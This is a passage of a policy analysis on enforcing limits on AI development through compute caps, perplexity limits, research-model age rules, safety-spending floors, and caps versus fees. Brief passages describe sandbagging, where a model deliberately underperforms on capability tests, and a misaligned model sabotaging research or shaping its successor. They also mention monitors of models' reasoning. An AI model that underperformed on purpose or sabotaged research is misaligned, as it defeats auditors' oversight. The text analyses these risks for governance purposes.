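Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think this ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and because governments have restricted nuclear and chemical weapons research before. But developing a new training method may take only an idea and a modest experiment, without the scarce materials that a nuclear weapon requires. Enforcement would have to rely heavily on interviews and whistleblowers.

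The threshold applies to total training FLOP, which raises the question of how to count post-training, the further training that turns a model's general knowledge into useful skills. DeepSeek-R1, for example, is already over the limit. Nobody may train it further if its past operations count, but a developer could keep improving it in instalments if only new operations do. Scher and colleagues warn that a method that made much better use of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) or inference would be a major risk to the agreement and might arrive with little notice.

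An earlier draft treaty, co-written by Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, also sets its ban at 10^24 FLOP and requires regulation from 10^21. It would prohibit possessing and using systems above the limit as well as developing them, so governments would have to withdraw GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 from service. Governments would therefore give up much more by joining it than by joining MIRI's version, but it also deals with dangerous models that already exist. It does not ban research into better algorithms. Instead, an annual conference would review the thresholds, and a new international agency would adjust them.

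Miotti's treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers now do most of their training arithmetic at 16 bits or fewer. Read literally, the treaty would leave most training arithmetic uncounted. If the parties counted every operation equally, they would treat an 8-bit operation like a 16-bit one, although an H100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second. They would need to agree on a rate for converting between the two.

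### Does training compute still predict capability?

Both drafts assume that larger training runs make more dangerous models. The main objection is that this link has weakened. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, which has traditionally taken most of the compute. They can then improve it through post-training, or have it work through a problem step by step before answering, which uses more compute during inference. Better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same compute in all of these.

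OpenAI's models illustrate the problem. Earlier GPT models each used roughly 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP. But Transformer reported in 2025 that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used less for GPT-5 than for the previous model. The article attributes the change partly to a shortage of chips and partly to more efficient ways of turning compute into performance. Epoch's researchers expected growth in pretraining to resume.

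Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest that nearly all its progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, came from post-training and reasoning. The quality of its pretraining barely changed in that period, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Pretraining improved quickly again from GPT-5.3 onwards, which OpenAI attributes mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A limit on pretraining runs would therefore have missed most of the progress up to late 2025, but might have restrained some of the progress in 2026.

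A compute cap may also need to count inference, the computation used to run trained models. Scher and colleagues write that governments must stop before anyone trains a system that could do catastrophic harm or substantially automate AI development. Once such a system exists, governments would have to control how people run it as well as what they train. OpenAI says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. This is not full automation, but it makes a treaty that covers only new training look less sufficient than it did in 2025.

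Governments could lower a compute cap's threshold as algorithms improve. But if efficiency tripled each year, the largest cluster that could go unmonitored would have to shrink by a factor of three each year, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues fear that this would eventually require monitoring consumer computers, which they consider undesirable and perhaps impossible. A lower threshold for new training runs also wouldn't limit the use of existing models.

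A cap on total capacity handles inference and post-training better, because it limits chips regardless of their use. However, a company could still shift chips from inference to training. According to one estimate cited by Transformer, OpenAI used 44 percent of its compute for inference. If so, it could raise its compute for training and experiments by almost 80 percent without buying a chip if it stopped serving customers. The lost revenue would deter most companies, but perhaps not a state that wanted a military lead. The parties could prevent this shift by requiring that a minimum share of compute go to serving customers. Neither the cap nor the minimum share would stop better algorithms from raising effective compute.

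Capability tests can detect gains from any source if they measure the right abilities. The AI Futures Project suggests using a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges results from many benchmarks. The score would give more weight to dangerous abilities and include some private tests that companies cannot prepare for. Outside auditors would have to see the results for unreleased models.

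A company near the limit might train its model to do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by briefly training the model on the tested tasks, which should reveal hidden skills. It thinks they could probably also detect it by having AI auditors review the company's research for signs of such training. But these checks would require far more access than counting chips.

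No single quantity does well on all three tests, so a robust agreement would probably combine two or more. Rivals could cap installed chips, which they can partly check from outside, and also limit capabilities to cover gains from algorithms and post-training. They could use the FLOP in a training run to decide which models need testing.

### Limiting which models do the research

An agreement could restrict which models a company may use to build the next one, instead of capping compute. The AI Futures Project proposes allowing only models that finished training at least about nine months earlier to conduct or assist AI research. The rule targets recursive self-improvement.

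The rule's effect depends on how fast AI is improving. If models' ability to do research doubles every year, a nine-month-old model has about 60 percent of the newest one's ability. If it doubles every three months, the older model has only an eighth. The rule therefore holds developers back only slightly if progress is slow and much more if it is fast, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will happen have less reason to oppose it. It would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its aims. The public would probably get to use each model before its developer could use it for research, which would give society more time to react.

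Auditors would have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether the work counts as AI research. This is easy if the model is designing a training run, but harder if it is fixing software that both researchers and customers use. The AI Futures Project would prefer to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them. It also mentions limiting the measured capability of research models, a more complicated alternative to limiting their age.

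A company could still give its old models more chips, more time to reason and better software tools. Its human researchers could keep improving the algorithms, and the rule doesn't limit the size of the next training run. The lag would slow automated research, but slowing the rest would also require a compute cap. Verifying the lag, like verifying a cap on the uses of chips, requires access inside the company, so it would be much harder for rival states than for rival companies that already host outside evaluators.

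### Limiting how well a model predicts text

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a limit on a property of the pretrained model itself. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that pretraining is the main source of a model's intelligence and that developers should use perplexity to compare their progress and set shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word, part of a word or symbol. For each token in a test text, the model assigns a probability, p, to the token that actually comes next. Over N tokens:

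log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(p)

Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity, and lower values of either mean better predictions. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely options.

OpenAI measures this on a fixed snapshot of company code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The probabilities below follow from OpenAI's scores if it uses natural logarithms, which is the usual practice:

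| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities in the last range, but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. He thinks AI could produce many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than researchers learn to monitor the results. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to pass it until they reach a concrete safety milestone. His example of a milestone, according to Free Press Journal, is a successor to the monitors that now check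 a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits and milestones would follow.

Perplexity falls whether a developer uses more chips or better algorithms, so a cap based on it would count gains that a FLOP limit misses. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made this point in a personal capacity and judged perplexity a better basis for pacing than compute alone, though not necessarily the right one. Sam Altman endorsed the proposal and suggested it could contribute to the standards companies promised to develop under the White House Accord.

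Much remains undecided. Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a starting date, as Business Standard reports, and he didn't specify the other measurements. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reproduces four weaknesses that he acknowledges:

- Developers train on different mixtures of data and use different test sets, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about.
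- It misses advances outside pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest score that is possible. As models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will mean larger jumps in intelligence.

The last point matters for successive limits, because lowering the limit by 0.02 might eventually allow a bigger leap than lowering it by 0.08 does now.

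Comparison is difficult partly because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of one quarter. Its log-perplexity on that word is 1.39. Another model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half. It predicts the whole word equally well, but its log-perplexity is 0.69. Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's tokenizer and, with permission, its test set. It reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggests measuring bits per byte in future. This measure divides the prediction error by the length of the original text, so it would score the two models in the example equally.

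The evidence that models gain particular abilities at particular scores is thin, because it comes from one company's account of a few models on one kind of text. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's models were improving in many ways at once, so the jump in mathematics may not have come from lower perplexity. He also reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI progress, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits having little held-out data. These doubts weaken the case for any specific limit more than the case for publishing the scores.

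A cap would also give developers close to the limit a reason to want worse scores, whereas they normally want good ones. Such a developer could train its model on less code, so that the model predicted OpenAI's test set badly, or stop pretraining early and put the remaining compute into post-training. Auditors could counter the first tactic by testing on many kinds of text. To counter the second, the parties would need to include a capability test or a separate limit on post-training among Pachocki's "other measurements".

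## How could a minimum for safety spending be defined and checked?

A company can obey a compute cap and still neglect safety. A minimum for safety spending addresses this. In the opening example, each company must devote at least 100,000 chips to safety research. The parties have to choose a unit for the minimum and decide which work counts towards it, and the second task is much harder.

### Money, staff or compute

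A minimum set in money can cover everything a safety team needs, including salaries, chips and grants to outside researchers. But a fixed sum becomes a smaller share of spending as a company grows. Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A minimum of $233 million per half-year would have fallen from 10 percent of that spending to less than 3 percent. Differences in wages and prices also make sums hard to compare between states, as they did in attempts to limit military budgets. Outsiders may not see the figures either. Anthropic's draft prospectus for its stock-market listing does not disclose how much it has spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

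Counting safety staff suits research that depends more on human judgement than on large experiments. But a headcount becomes less informative as AI takes over research. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. In a headcount, a safety researcher who directs a thousand agents counts the same as one who works alone. A company can also change job titles to inflate the count.

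If the minimum is a fixed share of compute, the amount required for safety grows with the company, and auditors can check it against records of computing jobs. The parties must specify which compute the share is measured against. If a company uses half its compute for research, a floor of 10 percent of research compute is 5 percent of the total. A compute floor also undercounts safety work that needs few chips. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic calls compute an imperfect measure of safety investment because some safety research relies more on human expertise.

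### What counts as safety research?

Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on research and a new agreement requires it to spend at least $1 billion of that on safety. It could comply by relabelling work it already does:

| Work | Cost | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability experiments | $400 million | Safety | Safety |
| Reducing false answers from its chatbot | $350 million | Product quality | Safety |
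| Testing new models before release | $250 million | Product development | Safety |
| Everything else | $9 billion | Capability | Capability |

A company could raise its reported safety spending from $400 million to $1 billion by relabelling existing accuracy work and product testing as safety, without hiring anyone or running new experiments. The new labels wouldn't be plainly false, since a false answer about medicine can hurt someone and testing can reveal dangerous behaviour. A narrower definition would stop the relabelling, but one that excluded all product testing would also exclude the tests most likely to catch a dangerous model.

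The same difficulty applies to individual experiments. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. A tool that shows why a model makes mistakes can help engineers remove dangerous behaviour or improve the model's coding. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and thinks a regulator would struggle to separate the two.

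The company also knows more than the auditor about what it hopes to learn from an experiment and how it plans to use the result. The auditor sees only some code and a description. Among the experiments that qualify as safety research, the company could choose those that help capability most, without lying.

### What companies have promised and measured

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites two earlier targets. In 2023, OpenAI pledged that over four years it would devote 20 percent of the compute it had already secured to aligning superintelligence. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

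OpenAI's pledge was based on the compute it had in 2023, so the pledged share of its total compute would shrink as the company grew. If a company with 100,000 chips pledges 20,000 of them and then expands to a million, the pledge covers only 2 percent of its chips. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for the work in May 2024, less than a year after the announcement. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said after resigning that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. The pledge included no public reporting, so outsiders couldn't check how much compute the team received.

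The call for a third was an appeal, not a commitment by any company, and it is broader than a safety floor because it includes ethical use. Anthropic has since published figures that give some idea of the gap. Soni reports that about 6 percent of the company's AI research compute went to safety in a sample week in July 2026, and 12 percent in the part of that research done by AI. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because, where work served safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability. If such work took up another 10 percent of research compute, counting it as safety would raise the reported share from 6 to 16 percent.

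The figure is lower as a share of all Anthropic's compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27 percent to serving paying customers. If the July week was typical, safety research used roughly 4 percent of the total.

One week may not be typical, and the labels behind the 6 percent were a best effort, as Gan points out. Anthropic plans its compute as a single pool, not by individual workload, so an auditor might first have to create the necessary records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that embedded evaluators monitor such figures, and the company wants other developers to publish theirs.

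If a company doesn't disclose its safety spending, outsiders can count its safety publications instead. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) uses a Google model to judge from each publication's title whether it is about safety. It cautions that a paper in Google DeepMind's index isn't equivalent to a post on the front page of OpenAI's or Anthropic's website. A count also treats a short post and a year-long project alike. Counting probably overstates the safety share, because companies have more reason to keep capability research secret.

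### Requiring companies to publish the work

The AI Futures Project proposes that leading US companies use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The project is confident that strict limits make sense once AI can fully automate software engineering, and recommends piloting a safety floor of 5 to 20 percent before then. To meet the full floors, Anthropic would have to devote about six times its estimated current share of compute to safety and more than two and a half times its current share to paying customers.

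Auditors would check that the company had published each experiment, so they would not have to decide whether it was safety research. According to the project, a company that used this compute for capability research would bear the full cost and share the benefit with all its competitors.

For example, suppose an experiment costs $10 million and would earn a company $30 million if it kept the result secret, but only $6 million if its competitors had the result too. Normally, the company wouldn't run the experiment if it had to publish the result. But the floor requires it to spend the $10 million on published work anyway, so it would compare the experiment with a safety experiment. If the safety experiment would earn $1 million, the company gains $29 million by disguising capability work as safety work when results stay secret, and $5 million when it has to publish them. Publication therefore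 makes the disguise much less profitable, but some motive remains. It also lets competitors and the public spot gross violations.

Publication has two main drawbacks. A company that must publish its code may avoid using its best models and methods in safety experiments, and findings from weaker models and methods may not apply to the systems that matter most. Published work can also help foreign rivals. The project would therefore require US companies to publish only their safety research while the United States acts alone, although it favours making all AI research public under an international agreement. It notes that secrecy is worth less if Chinese companies would steal the methods anyway.

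To balance these costs, the project suggests building up the floor in stages:

- It starts at about 5 percent, low enough to be tolerable even if companies in effect spent it all on capability research.
- Companies publish all results and code by default, apart from exceptions approved in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture.
- Researchers can ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more in particular cases. The auditors see the full records and make sure that any capability progress is published.
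- The regulator adjusts the rules until the work produces progress on safety without too much on capability, and then raises the floor, perhaps to 25 percent.

Because of the exceptions, an auditor must still judge whether the withheld material contains a capability advance, but that is a smaller task than classifying everything.

Companies could also meet the minimum by donating compute to nonprofit safety groups. Those groups have no commercial model to improve, so they have less reason to disguise capability work as safety work. They might still need access to a company's unreleased models to do relevant research. They would also need time to grow before they could use that much compute, since a quarter of Anthropic's compute would cost about $4.5 billion a year at its early 2026 spending rate.

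The customer floor has its own loopholes. A company could sell compute to an outside firm that uses it to generate training data and sells the data back. A company could also train new models on its customers' conversations. The project would prohibit companies from buying AI-generated data from outside and from training on customer data.

### Checking without publication

The AI Futures Project considers a second design competitive with its own. Companies would keep their safety research private, and outside auditors would verify that it was safety research. The auditors would also estimate how much each company could gain by using any capability insights from that research in its leading models, and the regulator would adjust the minimum accordingly.

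Safety teams could then work on the best models without revealing their methods. But the auditors would have to solve the classification problem and predict the value of unfinished research. This might be possible for evaluators embedded in American companies. It would be much harder under a treaty in which two states promised to match each other's safety research, because each would have to show the other some of its most valuable methods.

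The Institute for Progress suggests an approach without a fixed minimum. The government would first identify the kinds of automated AI research most likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff to serving customers, developing new applications, making models safer or helping society withstand AI's effects.

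This reduces the need to separate safety research from other acceptable work, though the government still has to define the dangerous activities. It also allows a company to shift all the resources to serving customers and none to safety research. That would slow the dangerous research, but wouldn't guarantee any new knowledge about how to make it safe.

### Who gives up the compute?

A company that has to do more safety research can take the compute from serving customers or from capability research. Gan compares these choices in the takeoff model described earlier, where the company starts by using 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers.

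| | Compute taken from customers | Compute taken from capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Capability progress | Stays on schedule | Slows down |
| Safety knowledge | Grows faster | Grows just as fast, and has more time to grow before each advance |
| Exposure to each model's risks | Unchanged | Lasts longer |
| Cost to customers | Less service during takeoff | Better models arrive later, and so does the compute freed when capability research ends |

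Gan limits customers' losses to 11.5 percent of the value of the service they would receive during a full-speed takeoff. If all the extra compute for safety comes from customers, the company can raise its safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 58 percent, with no delay in capabilities. Doing more of the safety research early lowers it to 51 percent for the same loss to customers. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger, and customers lose less service early on because the company has less compute and weaker models to offer.

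Moving a percentage point of compute from capability research to safety reduces the hazard by 25 percent more than moving it from customers, because slower capability research gives safety research more time before each advance. Taking the compute from capability research also delays the end of takeoff by about three days. If customers could immediately use all the compute that capability research frees when takeoff ends, they lose a lot from that delay, and taking compute from them instead removes more hazard per unit of service lost. If they couldn't use any of the freed compute, taking it from capability research is better.

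Which source is cheaper also depends on how much of its compute the company uses for research. If capability research uses more than 64 percent, Gan finds that it is the cheaper source even if customers could use all the compute it frees, because losing one percentage point slows a large research effort only slightly. Gan argues that this applies to Anthropic, since at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. But that figure includes free users, internal use and safety research. Excluding free users lowers the minimum to the 66 percent that Tom's Hardware estimates, and subtracting 6 percent of that for safety lowers it to 62 percent, so the true share could be above or below 64 percent. Epoch AI estimates cited by Gan put OpenAI's research share at about three quarters in 2024 and half in 2025, so the cheaper source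 may differ between companies and change from year to year.

A safety floor alone lets the company choose where to take the compute from, and a company in a race would want to take it from customers rather than capability research. The AI Futures Project's 70 percent customer floor prevents that. Starting from Gan's shares, the two floors together would raise customers' share by 25 percentage points and safety's by 20, and cut capability research from 50 to 5 percent.

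Safety research would undo some of that cut. In its modelling, the AI Futures Project assumes that the 25 percent spent on safety would advance capability as much as another 5 percent spent on capability. Gan assumes that the speed of research varies with the square root of its compute. Under that assumption, a share of 5 percent would slow capability research to about 32 percent of its full speed at the same date and level of capability, or to about 45 percent with the spillover from safety research.

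The two proposals also differ on timing. The AI Futures Project would start the safety floor low and raise it as auditors gained experience, while Gan's model implies that safety research should peak at the start of takeoff. A pilot before takeoff would let auditors gain experience with a low floor, so that the floor could be high when takeoff starts.

### What a spending floor cannot promise

A minimum can ensure that companies devote a given amount of compute to work that auditors or the public can examine, but not that the work makes AI safer. Gan assumes that half of what a company learns about safety at the starting allocation needs no dedicated compute, for example because it comes from studying models already in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of safety compute. Under these assumptions, raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent would multiply safety compute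 by five but speed up learning by only about 60 percent.

The effect on risk varies even more. Gan calculates what happens when a company keeps 14.5 percent of its compute in safety research under different assumptions about how productive that research is:

| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe at full speed | With 14.5% of compute for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the baseline | 98% | 97% |
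| Baseline | 75% | 58% |
| One and a half times the baseline | 51% | 31% |

The company would pass the same audit in all three cases. Nobody yet knows which case is closest to reality, and The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus calls the returns on its safety investments unclear. A company could also fill its quota by repeating old tests on thousands of chips. Publication would expose the waste, but someone would have to judge the quality of the research to stop it.

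Some valuable safety measures don't count as safety research. The AI Futures Project gives the example of companies agreeing to use algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. A company that did so would sacrifice a lot of efficiency for safety without getting any closer to its minimum for safety spending. A limit on assessed risk would reward that choice. But the project warns that such a limit might not encourage long-term alignment research, which may do little to reduce risk in the coming months, whereas a spending minimum would at least reserve compute for it.

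## Should an agreement fix the amount of compute or its price?

If rivals knew exactly what restraint costs and how much danger it removes, they could get the same result by capping the chips used for capability research or by charging a fee for each one. For any cap, some fee would lead a company to use the same number of chips, and finding the right fee takes the same information as finding the right cap.

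*Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), by the economist Martin Weitzman, shows that fixing an amount and fixing a price have different results when costs are uncertain and the rule can't be revised as soon as they become known. The paper covers regulation in general, with pollution as one example, and assumes a single authority that wants the best overall result. That assumption fits a government regulating its own companies better than it fits two rival states.

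### A worked comparison

In this invented example, company A would use one million chips for capability research without an agreement. Let q be the compute it gives up, in units of 100,000 chips. The benefit, B(q), is the value of the risk avoided, and the cost, C(q), is the value of the research lost, both in billions of dollars a year. A gives up its least valuable work first, so the marginal cost (the cost of giving up one more unit) rises with q. A expects it to be 2q. At five units, the marginal cost and the marginal benefit are both 10. The authority can therefore aim for five units by either capping A at 500,000 chips or charging it $10 billion a year for every 100,000 chips it uses.

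The marginal cost then turns out to be either 2 higher or 2 lower than expected, with equal probability. Under the cap, A gives up 500,000 chips anyway. Under the fee, it gives up chips only as long as that costs less than paying for them, so it gives up 400,000 if costs are high and 600,000 if they are low. The fee spares A the most expensive restraint and obtains more when restraint is cheap, but the authority no longer controls the risk. Whether that is a good trade depends on how quickly the marginal benefit falls:

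| Fall in marginal benefit per unit | Costs high: 100,000 fewer chips given up than under the cap | Costs low: 100,000 more chips given up than under the cap | Average gain from using the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A saves 11, safety loses 13 | A loses 9, safety gains 7 | −2 |
| 1 | A saves 11, safety loses 10.5 | A loses 9, safety gains 9.5 | +0.5 |

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let x be the shock to marginal cost, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². Close to the best cap, q̂, the two curves are approximately straight lines:

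marginal cost = C' + x + C''(q − q̂)

marginal benefit = B' + B''(q − q̂)

C'' is the slope of marginal cost, which is positive, and B'' is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative. At the best cap, C' equals B', and the best fee equals both. Weitzman's result then follows in four steps:

1. The company gives up compute until its marginal cost equals the fee, so it forgoes q̂ − x/C'' instead of q̂.
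2. The expected benefit changes by σ²B''/(2C''²). This is a loss, because when marginal benefit is falling, giving up too little does more harm than giving up too much does good.
3. The expected cost falls by σ²/(2C''), because the company gives up less when restraint is expensive and more when it is cheap.
4. Adding the saving to the change in benefit gives the fee's expected advantage over the cap:

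Δ = σ²(B'' + C'') / (2C''²)

In the example, C'' is 2, and shocks of plus or minus 2 have a variance of 4. If B'' is −6, Δ is 4 × (−6 + 2) / 8 = −2, so the cap is better. If B'' is −1, Δ is 4 × (−1 + 2) / 8 = +0.5, so the fee is better. In general, the fee is better when marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit.

Uncertainty about the benefit doesn't appear in the formula because a company's response to a fee depends only on its own costs. Misjudging the danger therefore does equal harm whether the agreement fixes the amount of compute or its price.

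The fee does badly when marginal cost is nearly flat, because a small error in estimating that cost then causes a large change in compute. If C'' were 0.5 instead of 2, the company would give up either 100,000 or 900,000 chips, and the cap would be better by 4 even with a B'' of −1. Racing companies might have nearly flat marginal costs if each extra chip adds about as much to their chance of winning as the one before. Nobody has measured either slope for AI. Weitzman also shows that uncertainty about how strongly companies respond to a price is another reason to prefer a cap.

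A fee has a different advantage when there are many companies, because those that lose less by giving up compute will give up more of it. By Weitzman's formula, with five companies whose costs vary independently, the result in the steeper case changes from −2 to +0.4. But AI developers buy similar chips and copy each other's methods, so their costs probably rise and fall together. If the correlation between their cost shocks is 0.8, the result is −1.5. An authority can also get much of this advantage under a cap by issuing a fixed number of permits and letting companies trade them. The total then stays fixed, although one company could buy enough permits to train a much larger model than any company could under equal caps.

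### When nobody knows where the danger starts

The case for a cap is very strong when the danger threshold is known. Weitzman's example is a river just clean enough for swimming, where a little more pollution does a lot of harm. If everyone knew that a company using more than 500,000 chips would produce a dangerous model, giving up the last 100,000 chips needed to get down to that number would be extremely valuable, and giving up more would be worth almost nothing. B'' would therefore be a very large negative number, and a fee that missed the target even slightly could be disastrous.

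If nobody knows where the threshold is, the benefit of giving up 100,000 chips is the damage from crossing the threshold multiplied by the chance that it lies within that range. Suppose crossing it would cause $100 billion of damage, and the other numbers stay the same:

| Chance that the threshold is between 500,000 and 600,000 chips | Chance that it is between 400,000 and 500,000 chips | B'' | Advantage of the fee |
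|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 7% | −6 | −2 |
| 10.5% | 9.5% | −1 | +0.5 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | +1 |

The parties therefore have reason to prefer a fee if they believe there is a threshold but don't know where it is. To justify a cap on these grounds, they need some idea of its location.

Larger damage weakens this argument because it magnifies any difference between the ranges. If crossing the threshold would cause $1 trillion of damage, the one-point difference in the middle row gives a B'' of −10, and the cap is better by 4. The parties would also want to give up more compute in that case. Weitzman's comparison also averages good and bad outcomes. In the last row, the fee raises the chance of crossing the threshold by ten percentage points if restraint is expensive and lowers it by ten if restraint is cheap. A government that couldn't accept the higher risk would choose the cap even though the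 fee does better on average.

### When cost and danger rise together

So far, the shock to the cost of restraint has been unrelated to the danger. In AI, the same discovery could raise both. Suppose a new training method makes every chip more productive. Giving up chips then costs companies more, but using them is also more dangerous. A fee would let companies use more chips just when each chip had become more dangerous.

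Weitzman allows for this by subtracting the covariance of the two shocks, divided by C'', from the fee's advantage. If the marginal benefit of restraint rises by $1 for every $2 rise in its marginal cost, the covariance in the example is 2. With a B'' of −1, the fee's advantage then falls from +0.5 to −0.5. A rise of 50 cents for every $2 would cancel the advantage. Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, finds that plausible numbers can change a recommendation for a price into one for a quantity in this way, and that the opposite reversal seems less likely.

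The opposite could still happen in AI. Solving a major safety problem might make compute more valuable, because companies could deploy better models, and make restraint less useful. A fee would then rightly let companies use more compute, while a fixed cap would needlessly hold them back.

The formula also changes if harm comes from something that accumulates. *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* (Newell and Pizer, 1998) adapts it to greenhouse gases, whose harm depends on the total amount in the atmosphere. Emitting too much in one year does harm in every later year, so the paper multiplies the slope of marginal benefit by a persistence factor. With no decay, constant benefits and a discount rate of 5 percent, the factor is 21. The paper multiplies the slope again if cost shocks last from year to year, because under a price the resulting errors add up instead of cancelling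 out. Both adjustments favour fixing the quantity over fixing the price.

Newell and Pizer nevertheless conclude that a price on greenhouse gases would bring several times the net benefit of a quantity limit. One year's emissions are so small compared with the existing stock that the marginal benefit of cutting emissions barely changes over the range a government could choose for that year. They warn that their general preference for prices may not hold if the stock is less than twenty times the yearly flow.

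The danger from AI also accumulates, since algorithms and trained models remain available after the computation that produced them. But each year's compute is much larger relative to the accumulated total than each year's greenhouse gas emissions are. If compute doubles every six months, as it does in Gan's takeoff model, the latest year accounts for about three quarters of all the compute ever used. The main reason for preferring a price in climate policy therefore doesn't apply to AI.

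Economists have also questioned whether that reason holds for climate policy. Karp and Traeger, in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed* (2018), point out that new technology persists, as pollution does. An invention that makes it cheaper to cut emissions today also lowers future emissions, and so reduces the harm that an extra tonne emitted today will do. The cost and harm curves therefore shift together, and they find that the relative size of these shifts matters as much as the curves' relative slopes. Berreby, Wang and Wang, in *Prices versus Quantities Revisited* (2021), reach the same conclusion for two economies that share a pollutant, which more closely resembles two states facing a common danger from AI.

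### Does dearer compute make AI safer?

Weitzman's comparison takes for granted that giving up compute reduces the risk. This is plausible for compute withheld from capability research, but a tax on all AI chips would make safety research more expensive too. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of everyone's total performance. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, which harms all of them. Apart from constants:

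performance = (compute for performance)^β

safety = (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

"Safety" here means the odds that a developer doesn't cause a disaster. The exponents α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe.

When the developers are identical, raising the price of compute makes a disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely if θ is smaller. This is because doubling the compute for both purposes multiplies the odds of safety by 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds start at 4 to 1. If θ is 1.5, doubling compute lowers the odds to about 3.4 to 1, so a tax that reduces compute makes a disaster less likely. If θ is 0.5, doubling compute raises the odds to about 4.8 to 1, so the tax makes a disaster more likely.

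Nobody knows the value of θ, and Jensen and colleagues note that there is far less evidence on how safety responds to compute than on how performance does. They tested their claims by solving the model for many combinations of numbers, so the claims are regularities they found and have not been proved. A fee on capability research alone would avoid making safety research more expensive, but the authority would then have to distinguish capability research from safety research, which is also the main difficulty with a safety floor.

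The model gives equally mixed results for subsidies:

- Making compute cheap enough for one developer can bring the risk of disaster close to zero, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can have the opposite effect. The result also depends on the assumption that the prize is fixed, so that a developer gains nothing from better performance once its lead is secure.
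- If one developer is more productive and safety is much harder to achieve in more capable systems, subsidising that developer is better than subsidising its rival. If the difficulty is very great, subsidising nobody is better still.
- Subsidising the more cautious developer is reliably better only if its rival thinks safety is far easier to achieve and only the winner can cause a disaster. When the cautious developer is the one that expects a disaster to cost it more, a subsidy for its less cautious rival is often better. The rival feels less pressure to cut corners once it is ahead, while the cautious developer gives up less safety to keep up.

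A government could use these results to decide which of its own companies to support. They are of little use to two rival states, because the surest way to reduce the risk in the model is to make one side unbeatable.

### A fee that companies choose to pay

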